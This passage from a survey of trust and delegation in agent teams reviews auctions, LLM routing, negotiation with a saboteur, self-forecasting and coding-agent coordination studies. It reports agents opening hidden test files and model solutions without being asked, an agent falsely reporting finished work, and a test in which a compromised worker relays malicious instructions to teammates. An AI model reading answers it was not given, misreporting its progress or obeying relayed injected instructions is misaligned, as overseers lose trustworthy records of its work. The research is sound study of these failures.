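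Ramchurn and colleagues note that other equilibria exist and that agents may do better by refusing to take part. They also object that the method collects feedback without considering how the centre will use it. A false report about a car repairer usually matters less than one about a bridge builder, but the payments do not reflect this, unlike the payments in the trust-based mechanism described earlier.

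### Using trust in a market

A requester can also act on its own estimates without revealing them, as in van Valkenhoef and colleagues' version of the continuous double auction. In the ordinary version, a trade takes place, usually at the average of the two prices, as soon as the highest bid reaches the lowest asking price, so the buyer has no chance to reject an unreliable seller.

The trust-based version adds a step after two offers match, in which both sides must commit to the deal and either can refuse. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8 and bids 7. A seller asks for 6.8, so the price would be 6.9. The seller delivers 85% of the time, which makes the purchase worth 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 to the buyer. The ordinary auction would complete the trade and leave the buyer 0.1 worse off on average, but in the trust-based version the buyer refuses. If the seller then lowers its asking price to 6.4,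 the price falls to 6.7 and both sides expect to gain.

The seller receives the money whether or not it delivers, so the buyer bears all the risk of non-delivery. Nobody has to report a reliability estimate to a centre, which removes the problem of false reports, but the market does not guarantee an efficient allocation.

Van Valkenhoef and colleagues simulated 50 buyers and 50 sellers, each trading at most one item. Sellers had costs between 6 and 8, and buyers valued the item at between 10 and 12. Traders made random offers within the limits set by their costs and values, so that the results would depend on the market's rules rather than on bidding skill. Buyers always paid. The researchers varied the sellers' average reliability and how much reliability differed among them, and ran each of the 65 combinations 300 times.

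| Alternative to accurate trust | Combinations in which accurate trust was better for buyers |
|---|---|
| Random trust | 64 of 65 |
| Treating every seller as certain to deliver, as in the ordinary auction | 57 of 65 |
| Using the average reliability for every seller | 43 of 65 |

Accurate trust was never significantly worse than any of these alternatives. The last comparison measures the benefit of knowing how reliable each seller is, rather than only how reliable sellers are in general. When every seller was equally reliable, there was no such benefit. Ignoring trust did little harm if all the sellers delivered more than about 82% of the time, because an average buyer, who valued the item at 11, would still gain at the typical price of 9.

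When every seller was 60% reliable, almost all the profit went to the sellers. The buyers used trust to decide whether to accept a trade but ignored it when they bid, so they often offered too much. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues conclude that a good bidding strategy would also have to account for reliability.

They also added random errors to the buyers' estimates. When sellers were unreliable, larger errors led to steadily larger losses, because some buyers overrated a seller and accepted a bad deal. When sellers delivered at least 80% of the time, the errors had almost no effect. However, every seller in this test was equally reliable, so the test measures the losses from accepting bad deals but not the losses from choosing a less reliable seller over a more reliable one.

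## Language-model teams that learn which members to rely on

A single reliability estimate for each worker can mislead when the worker is good at some kinds of task and poor at others. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, found this pattern in two language models on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easier problems and 38.0% of the harder ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.5% and 56.5%. A team that kept one score for each model would send every problem to Claude, which would solve 75% of them. Sending the easier problems to GPT-4o instead would raise the total only to 76%, but the gain is far larger when team members have sharper specialities.

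Qiao's method, published in April 2026, lets each agent decide whether to do a task itself or pass it to a teammate. The agent keeps a separate record for each combination of teammate, skill and kind of task. There are twelve kinds of task, defined by difficulty (easy, medium or hard), whether the task depends on other steps and whether it needs tools.

Each record uses the Beta method but starts from the teammate's own claim about its reliability. If the claim counts as two imaginary results, a claimed reliability of 0.9 becomes 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures. Real results soon outweigh this starting value. Qiao assumes that the agents share a goal and do not lie.

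### A delegation decision

The method scores each candidate by

score = mean − 0.5 × standard deviation

The mean is the reliability estimate, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that estimate is. An agent delegates only if a teammate's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05.

Suppose an agent has a hard debugging task and two teammates that could do it. To keep the example simple, each teammate's record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

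| Candidate | Record on this kind of task | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 12 successes in 20 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Newcomer | 1 success in 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Experienced teammate | 15 successes in 20 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A teammate needs a score above 0.59 to be given the task, so the agent delegates to the experienced one. If only the newcomer were available, the agent would keep the task because of the penalty for uncertainty, even though the newcomer's mean is 0.08 higher than the agent's.

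The penalty makes it harder for a new worker to get a first chance. Qiao tested it in a simulation where a new kind of task arrived and the specialists had no record on it. The method never delegated wrongly, while a version without the penalty did so 13.6% of the time. But the specialists' true success rate was 35% and the generalist's was 40%, so keeping the task was always right. If the specialists had been better, each failure to delegate would have been a mistake.

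Qiao also cites a standard theorem under which the total loss from poor choices grows more and more slowly, but that theorem covers rules that add a bonus for uncertainty and so keep testing less familiar options. A rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty can abandon a good teammate after an unlucky start and then incur the same average loss on every later task.

### What separate records gained

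Qiao tested the method on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, using three agents based on GPT-4o. One agent specialised in web searches, another specialised in running code, and the third was a generalist. Qiao compared the method with a system that used one fixed score per skill, a router trained on features of the tasks, and AutoGen, a framework in which agents coordinate by conversation.

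| Method | All tasks | Easiest level | Hardest level | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADMAS-CTX | 44.2% | 48.5% | 18.0% | 5.1 |
| Fixed skill scores | 38.1% | 48.2% | 5.1% | 4.5 |
| Trained router | 36.2% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| AutoGen | 35.4% | 46.1% | 6.5% | 18.4 |

The method made almost no difference on the easiest tasks. On the hardest tasks, fixed scores led the team to rely on the coding specialist because it had succeeded on easy tasks.

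Qiao tested two agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. One agent made quick local edits and the other worked across whole code repositories. They resolved 22.3% of issues with fixed scores, 26.5% with separate records but no penalty, and 31.4% with both separate records and the penalty, so the penalty accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. Nearly all the improvement came from issues with chained dependencies, where the success rate rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

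Tasks must first be sorted by kind. On SWE-bench Lite, a simple text rule did this with 85% accuracy. When Qiao lowered the sorting accuracy to 50%, the team resolved 21.8% of issues, about the same as with fixed scores. Sorting tasks into more kinds can also hurt performance, because each record then contains fewer results. Moving from three kinds to twelve reduced accuracy on GAIA from 44.2% to 39.5%.

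Newer models have since surpassed both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping separate records still makes sense if the newer models have uneven abilities, but the gain depends on how uneven they are.

### A memory without fixed categories

Σ-Mem, which Feng and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids the need to sort tasks into categories. A central model represents each question as a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two questions are. After someone marks a peer's answer, the memory stores the result. Feng and colleagues store results in a matrix, but the peer's score on a new question works out, up to a constant factor, as a sum over past questions:

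score = sum of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × similarity² × discount for age

A right answer to a question with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.81 before the discount, while a wrong answer to one with a similarity of 0.3 subtracts 0.09. A second record tracks which peers tend to be right on the same questions, which helps the central model judge whether agreement between two peers is independent evidence.

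The researchers trained the system with three small peers: one for mathematics, one for answering questions from documents, and one for coding. They then tested it on six benchmarks from other fields, using each of five Qwen models (0.6 to 9 billion parameters) as the central model.

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random peer | 54.9% |
| Best single peer | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
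| Peer with the highest memory score | About 60.7% |
| Vote weighted by memory scores | About 60.9% |
| Best peer for each subtest, chosen with hindsight | 60.8% |

The memory beat a majority vote by less than two percentage points, but it came close to what would have been possible with perfect knowledge of each peer's strengths. Choosing a peer by its memory score also requires only one peer's answer, while a vote requires all three.

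The Σ-Mem memory helped much more when a weak central model had a fixed preference for the wrong peer. In a test that changed which peers were reliable, the smallest Qwen model chose the mathematics peer for 1,830 of 2,685 questions and was right 46.2% of the time. With Σ-Mem, it chose that peer only 81 times, and its accuracy rose to 71.1%.

However, when half the history supported the old pattern and half the new one, the memory lowered the accuracy of all four larger models by two to four points. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory was accurately recording ambiguous evidence. The memory also has no separate measure of uncertainty, so apart from the discount for age, ten right and ten wrong answers to similar questions cancel out and leave the same score as no record.

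The memory depends on someone marking the answers. Accuracy improved steadily as the researchers increased the share of marked questions from 5% to 100%. Many real tasks provide no such marks, or provide them only much later.

### Judging peers from a transcript

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could judge its peers from their past answers. The model saw earlier questions and each peer's answers, and had to work out for itself who had been right.

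Ordinary training did not teach small models to rely on peers according to their track records. In a preliminary test, researchers trained models to give correct final answers alongside two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, then swapped the peers' behaviour. A model that relied on track records would have followed the peer that was now wrong. When Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to judge the current arguments and largely ignored the history. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

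Zhou and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. The model first summarises how reliable each peer has been, from the history alone. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary, but not the original transcript. This way, the peers' latest arguments cannot influence the model's summary of their reliability.

In the main tests, the model had four peers and five past questions. In the harder version, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible arguments for wrong answers. On science questions from the GPQA benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer 85% to 92.5% of the time, and two smaller Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

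Identifying the reliable peer led to better answers. When Qwen 3-8B saw only the peers' final answers, it answered 75% of the GPQA questions correctly if it had identified the reliable peer, and 33% if it had not. The next table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The last column covers cases where the peer with the good record is wrong and a peer with a poor record is right.

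| Model | Working alone | With the two-stage method | After the peers swap roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Compared with working alone, Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points when the record was a good guide and lost 39 when it was not. On these figures, relying on the record is better than working alone only if the record is a poor guide less than about 22% of the time. GPT-5-mini gained less from a reliable peer, but after the swap it still did slightly better than when working alone, probably because it checked the trusted peer's answer.

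Real teams rarely include a member who is always right. When the peers were ordinary models answering as well as they could, strong models gained little or nothing. GPT-5.2 scored 84.4% alone on MMLU-Pro and at most 86.7% with the method, while Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the method than alone. The test sets contained only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 90% to 100% on GPQA in the harder version is a difference of four questions.

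### Knowing whom to trust without acting on it

Even a correct judgement of a peer has no effect if the model ignores it when deciding. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, measured this problem in repeated negotiations using the TASMAN system. Unlike the shared-goal teams above, these agents have their own interests. "Trust" here is a score from 0 to 1 for how cooperatively a party has behaved, not an estimate of whether it will complete a task.

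Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. Each party has its own private valuation of the options, and a deal needs four votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The same parties play 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and only their trust scores carry over from one game to the next. Every game contains at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest parties.

The researchers compared three ways of updating trust:

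- **Beta record.** The model counts cooperative and uncooperative acts, and a formula turns the counts into a score.
- **Rubric.** The model scores five set behaviours, such as how often a party rejects deals that the rest of the group accepts.
- **Free-form.** The model chooses its own criteria.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in more than 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

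Agents running on both main models quickly recognised the saboteur. By the fifth game, in groups with two hard bargainers, honest parties gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either model under any method. The agents did better only when the researchers also told them how to use trust in their proposals and votes.

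Sarker and colleagues tested whether the advice worked by improving the trust scores. They took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to agents that had it. The table shows agreement rates in groups with one hard bargainer. Without any trust scores, Grok agents in these groups reached agreement in 45.5% of games.

| How agents updated trust | Scores only | Same scores, with advice | New scores, with advice |
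|---|---|---|---|
| Beta record | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Most of the gain came from using the same information differently, but that information still had to be accurate. With the same advice but every score fixed at 0.5, the agreement rate was 49.0%. With random scores it was 55.5%, not significantly different from the rate without trust.

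Recognising the saboteur was not enough, because a deal the saboteur votes against passes only if all four honest parties vote for it. A hard bargainer can therefore block an acceptable deal by rejecting it in the hope of a better one. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games played by Gemini agents with trust scores. The agent holding out usually knew who the saboteur was, but in only 0.8% of cases recognised that its own vote was decisive.

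Gemini's free-form scores were the most accurate in those groups, but the advice did not significantly change its agreement rate there. Its agents ignored or set aside their trust in 74% to 94% of the decisive rejections, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. CADMAS-CTX avoids this problem by using a formula, rather than a conversation, to turn the estimates into an assignment.

### Do models predict their own success?

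A team with no record of a new member's performance may have to rely on the member's forecast of its own success. The forecasts described earlier were mostly too high, but none of those experiments penalised a model for failing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) added a penalty to see whether models would learn from it.

The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. A success earned one simulated dollar, a failure lost one, and declining cost nothing. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even on average.

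Learning to decline contracts is worthwhile only if the model can predict which ones it is likely to fail. A model that accepts 70% of the contracts it can complete and 30% of the others earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 dollars per contract. A model that accepts at random earns nothing on average, no matter how many it declines.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them by the fifth offer. These models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to make almost no profit. Every model still forecast a success rate above 50%, even after failing about half the time.

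The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the main fault lay in the forecasts. Penalties like those in payment on results can therefore help some models choose tasks more carefully, but the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. In this test, the researchers switched off the reasoning models' step-by-step reasoning so that these models could not solve the tasks before making a forecast.

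An estimate of success made after the work is finished isn't necessarily more accurate than one made before. In the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, another copy of each model reviewed the completed work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
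| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. A requester can correct for a model that is always too optimistic by lowering all its estimates, but this adds no information about which pieces of work to accept, and these estimates contain little of it.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For Claude, it also raised the figure in the last column to 64%, although with 100 tasks that increase could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad work, so a simple correction of the original estimates would have been more accurate.

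Evidence on forecasts of success made partway through a task is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed through software tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts for successes and failures. The results may differ partly because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read the record.

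Newer models have surpassed those in both experiments. The first tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second tested the three models in the table. A later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was still overconfident in the mathematics experiment described earlier.

### Follow the expert or average everyone's view?

A team that knows its best member still has to decide how much weight to give the others. Suppose three members answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. One member, the expert, is right 95% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 82% of the time, so the team should always follow the expert. If the expert is right only 65% of the time, a majority vote is slightly better, at 67%. The two approaches are equally good when the expert is right about 69% of the time.

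Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that language-model teams tend to compromise even when one member knows much more. In one task, four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent received the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds, then a majority vote decided the team's answer.

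The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when the other members did not know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list and explained why. A teammate acknowledged the explanation, then proposed a compromise ranking.

Teams did worse when they made more such compromises and better when their members deferred to the expert. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. If every member's view has equal weight, the expert's share falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

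These discussions used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have surpassed. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the expert could change from one problem to the next.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
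|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that did not know who the expert was fell short of the scores in the last column by 6.3% to 41.1%, although Pappu and colleagues report these figures as the shortfall "even when told who the expert is". On Humanity's Last Exam, naming the expert reduces the shortfall from 41% to 24%. Teams that knew the expert also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

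The benchmark results also complicate the paper's conclusion that using expertise is harder than identifying it. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap between the team's score and the last column. The ranking tasks support the conclusion better, since naming the expert made little difference on two of the three. A real team would also struggle to identify experts this accurately. The researchers chose the expert for each problem by checking which models had answered it correctly, whereas a track record shows only which models have tended to be right on similar problems.

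Compromise protects a team from a bad member. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered, because the team diluted the saboteur's opinion just as it had diluted the expert's. Giving more weight to a trusted member removes some of that protection, as shown by Gemini 3 Flash's losses when its reliable peer began to give wrong answers.

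## Coding agents that build on each other's unfinished work

A team that answers questions can compare its members' finished answers before choosing one, but agents that write a program together often can't wait for each other to finish. Each relies on code that another agent has only promised. If that agent doesn't deliver, the code that depends on its work can fail even when it is sound.

### Two features in one codebase

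*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same open-source software library. They work on separate copies and can't see each other's code, but they can send each other messages at any time. When both have finished, the researchers merge their changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes every test.

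The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features could work together, but their separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77% of tasks. The two agents share a goal, but because their changes can conflict, each needs to know what the other is doing.

For comparison, a single agent wrote both features. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

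| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone but only 183 in pairs, so a requester who judged a pair by its members' solo results would greatly overestimate how many tasks it could complete. These results date from January 2026, and newer models have since surpassed all five models tested, so the scores do not show how well current models cooperate.

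Larger teams did worse still. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and the features succeeded or failed independently, the rate would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

### Why talking did not help

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate, but their messages made no significant difference to the success rate. The messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the two sets of changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. However, changes that merge without conflicts can still fail to work together.

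In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, and by default it was supposed to treat them as the same. The agent responsible for that option set the default correctly, but its partner reported the opposite setting. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message confirming the setting would have prevented this.

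The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to find out what went wrong. They attributed 26% to missing communication, such as a direct question that the partner never answered. Another 32% involved broken commitments, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 42% involved wrong expectations, in which one agent clearly described its work but its partner carried on as though that work were not happening. These shares are rough because they come from only 50 cases.

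### A partner that only thinks it has finished

One of the broken commitments involved a constructor, the code that sets up a new object. Agent A promised to add two settings to it, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later reported that it had added both. Agent B did not question or check this. After the merge, the constructor accepted only `fallback_processor`, so the program stopped with an error when it tried to pass `max_batch_size`.

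Suppose B writes code that needs the missing setting. B's code works 95% of the time if A has added the setting, and always fails otherwise. If A's reports of finished work are true 70% of the time, B's code works in only about 67% of merged programs (0.7 × 0.95). A requester who judged B by these results would underestimate B, because its code still works 95% of the time when the setting is there.

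Carrier 2 in the earlier delivery example can see whether the parcel has arrived, but B doesn't detect that A's part is missing. B therefore puts full effort into an attempt that can't succeed. The helicopter pilots' STEAM program includes a duty to report failures, based on joint intentions theory, but that duty doesn't solve this problem if A mistakenly concludes that it has finished.

If B could inspect A's code, it would have to decide whether checking was worth the effort. Suppose B's feature is worth 100, and checking A's code and repairing it if necessary takes effort worth 5 on average. B can then expect 95 − 5 = 90 from checking, and 95 times the chance that A's report is true from relying on A's report. Checking is better unless A's reports are true at least about 95% of the time.

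In CooperBench, B can't check A's work because A's code is on a separate copy, and B can't safely redo the work either. In another task, an agent was adding a rule for recognising a type of identifier and warned its partner not to add the same rule. The partner added its own version anyway, and the merge kept that version, which was wrong. The merged program can therefore fail when an agent trusts a false report or when it duplicates its partner's sound work.

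Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem. Models learn to look for evidence before accepting a claim, but an agent working on a separate copy has to accept claims it can't verify. The researchers recommend replacing promises with something the partner can check, such as the exact first line of a function pasted into a message. In successful runs, agents sometimes did something similar by agreeing on exact line numbers or both confirming who would do what.

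### Separating coordination from missing information

Two agents may produce incompatible code because neither has complete information, or because they make different choices from the same information. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tried to measure these causes separately. Each task was to write a class, a set of functions that share some data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote every other function without communicating.

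To provoke disagreements, the researchers told one agent in each pair to always store data as lists and the other to always use dictionaries, which store each item under a label. A function that expects a list will often fail if it receives a dictionary. The class's constructor shows which structure to use, and the agents could see it in some runs but not in others. The table gives the average share of tests that Claude Sonnet 4 passed on 50 tasks.

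| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered performance by 11.2 percentage points, which is the effect of missing information alone. Splitting the work between two agents that could both see the constructor lowered it by 15.7 points, which Chacón Sartori attributes to coordination. Doing both lowered it by 31.1 points, slightly more than the sum of the two effects.

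These figures are averages over four versions of the instructions, from full descriptions with examples to a bare list of function names. More detail helped, but even with full descriptions and a visible constructor, two agents passed 70.8% of the tests, compared with 88.4% for one agent.

The coordination figure also includes the effect of the opposing instructions, which the single agent did not receive. Chacón Sartori argues that the gap comes from working independently, since it remained when both agents could see the constructor. But the agents still had opposing instructions in that test, so it can't show how large the gap would be without them. The main experiment also used a more random setting for the pairs than for the single agent. Pairs with no assigned preferences would give a better estimate of the gap that dividing work causes in an ordinary team.

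In a further test, a third agent had to combine the two incompatible halves. When it was given only the function names, its code passed 52.7% of the tests. When it was given the full description, its code passed 88.9%, about the same as one agent working alone with that description. Adding a list of the conflicts between the two halves did not help when the agent had only the function names, and it lowered the score to 82.3% when the agent had the full description.

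The description was more useful than a list of conflicts because the third agent could learn from it which choice was right. However, an agent with the full description can rewrite whatever doesn't fit, so its high score doesn't show that the first two agents' work saved it any effort.

### The rounding rule that nobody owned

A team can fail even when its instructions contain all the necessary information, if it divides that information in the wrong place. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs by teams of up to 16 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They logged every message and every use of the agents' file tools, then tested the finished program.

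One job was to write an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Each agent owned one or more consecutive steps and received detailed instructions only for those.

| Agents | Steps each | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 of 10 |

All ten failures involved the same rounding mismatch between steps 7 and 8. Step 7 calculated the tax and was supposed to pass it on unrounded, while step 8 was supposed to round every figure once at the end. Rounding too early can change the result. For example, three charges of 10.4 cents come to 31 cents if you round the total but 30 if you round each charge first.

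In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could see both halves of the rule. In the eight-agent team, different agents owned the two steps, and neither was responsible for making sure the steps agreed. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled it.

Multiplying the agents' individual chances of success would not have predicted this result. Destefanis and Aste found that each agent's step was correct, but the project also depended on an agreement about rounding that no agent had been assigned to make. STEAM's pilots had a similar problem when their orders named no scout, although a missing scout is easier to notice.

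Giving every agent a single step can work. On a different chain with 16 steps, teams of 16 agents succeeded in all 30 runs. The number of boundaries between agents seems to matter less than whether steps that share a rule go to different agents. In the eight-step chain, a requester who knew that steps 7 and 8 shared a rule could give both to one agent and each of the other six steps to its own agent.

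Appointing a leader did not reliably improve the success rate in these experiments. In some teams, the researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator but didn't tell the others. Messages did not become concentrated on that agent.

Destefanis and Aste also found a problem with using test results as a track record. The logs showed that agents opened the hidden test files in 234 runs and read the model solution in 77, though they had not been asked to look for the tests. When the researchers repeated some of the experiments with decoys in place of the real files, agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of runs. If agents can reach a requester's tests, the requester may therefore record a success that partly reflects access to the answers. The main findings held when the researchers excluded the affected runs.

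### Checking work against recorded agreements

In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the software that runs the agents checks their promises. Under this Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, agents can't send one another free-form messages and instead communicate through structured records. Some records describe useful discoveries about the code, and others list what each agent has agreed to deliver.

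A lead agent first divides the program into modules and assigns them to workers. Suppose worker A owns a module that B needs.

1. A records what its module will offer, including the names of its functions and the inputs they accept.
2. The software creates a placeholder with those names and inputs, so B can start writing code that uses the module.
3. When A submits its finished module, the software compares the code with the record and rejects it if they clearly differ.
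4. A either corrects the code or revises the record. If it revises the record, B can't finish until it has read the new version.

In the constructor example, this check should have caught the missing `max_batch_size` setting as soon as A submitted its code, if A had recorded both settings. B would not have to rely on A's report that it had finished. The software also passes on discoveries when they become relevant. For example, if one worker finds that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, another worker sees a note about it when opening that function.

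Xue and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole program from a written description. They compared it with a single agent, a team that could exchange free-form messages, and a team whose manager merged and tested each member's work. All the teams had three workers and the same initial plan. The table shows the average share of tests passed on one benchmark, Doc2Repo, for four of the five models.

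| Model | One agent | Team with messages | Team with a merging manager | Team with AECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 52% | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 54% | 42% | 57% |

These models are newer than those in the CooperBench experiment, but dividing the work could still hurt their performance a lot. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate was 19 points lower in a team that exchanged messages than when it worked alone. AECP recovered almost all of that loss, but the team still did no better than a single agent. It helped Claude Sonnet 5 more, raising the team's score to 11 points above a single agent's.

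Across all five models and three benchmarks, AECP scored 52.1% on average, compared with 47.1% for one agent. AECP's score was 28% higher, in relative terms, than that of the team with messages. AECP used 46% more output tokens, the units of text a model produces, than one agent.

The agents broke their recorded agreements often enough for the checks to matter. In one set of runs, the software found at least one violation in 54% of tasks. But it examines the code without running it, so it can detect a missing input or the wrong type of result more easily than wrong behaviour. For example, it would probably accept a tax figure that was rounded too early, because the figure is still a number, and the invoice program would fail.

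Some projects do not need a team. When Xue and colleagues let the lead choose how many workers to use on 104 tasks, it assigned one worker to 39 of them. Those tasks took 403 seconds on average, compared with 749 seconds for a team of three, and the scores were the same. Over all 104 tasks, letting the lead choose the team size reduced the average time by 19% without lowering the average score.

Removing messages also blocked one way for a compromised worker to do damage. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. With messages, the instructions reached other workers in 19 cases and changed their code in eight. With AECP, they reached no other workers, because the compromised worker tried to send a message but could not. The researchers did not test instructions hidden in the records or in the shared code.

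### Teams of up to a thousand agents

Some much larger teams have completed difficult projects in 2026. In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that software can verify line by line. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A researcher and dozens of agents produced the proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

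In *Prove2Me* (2026), DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform that solved the problem. The group reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of how the parts depended on one another and duplicated work. The platform, also called Prove2Me, kept a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so many agents could work at once without editing the same code.

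In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second proof by a team of 1,000 agents, which used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's guidance. The lead agent had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the 999 helpers had instructions to expect work from it. In Destefanis and Aste's experiments, by contrast, only the coordinator knew about its role. That difference may have mattered, but neither project tested it.

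The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each wrote and tested its proofs on a separate virtual machine, then submitted them to a shared collection, where an automatic grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project and produced a proof a seventh as long.

The agents also had a head start, because they received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved. They used a newer model as well. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more agents. Martin also reports that when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

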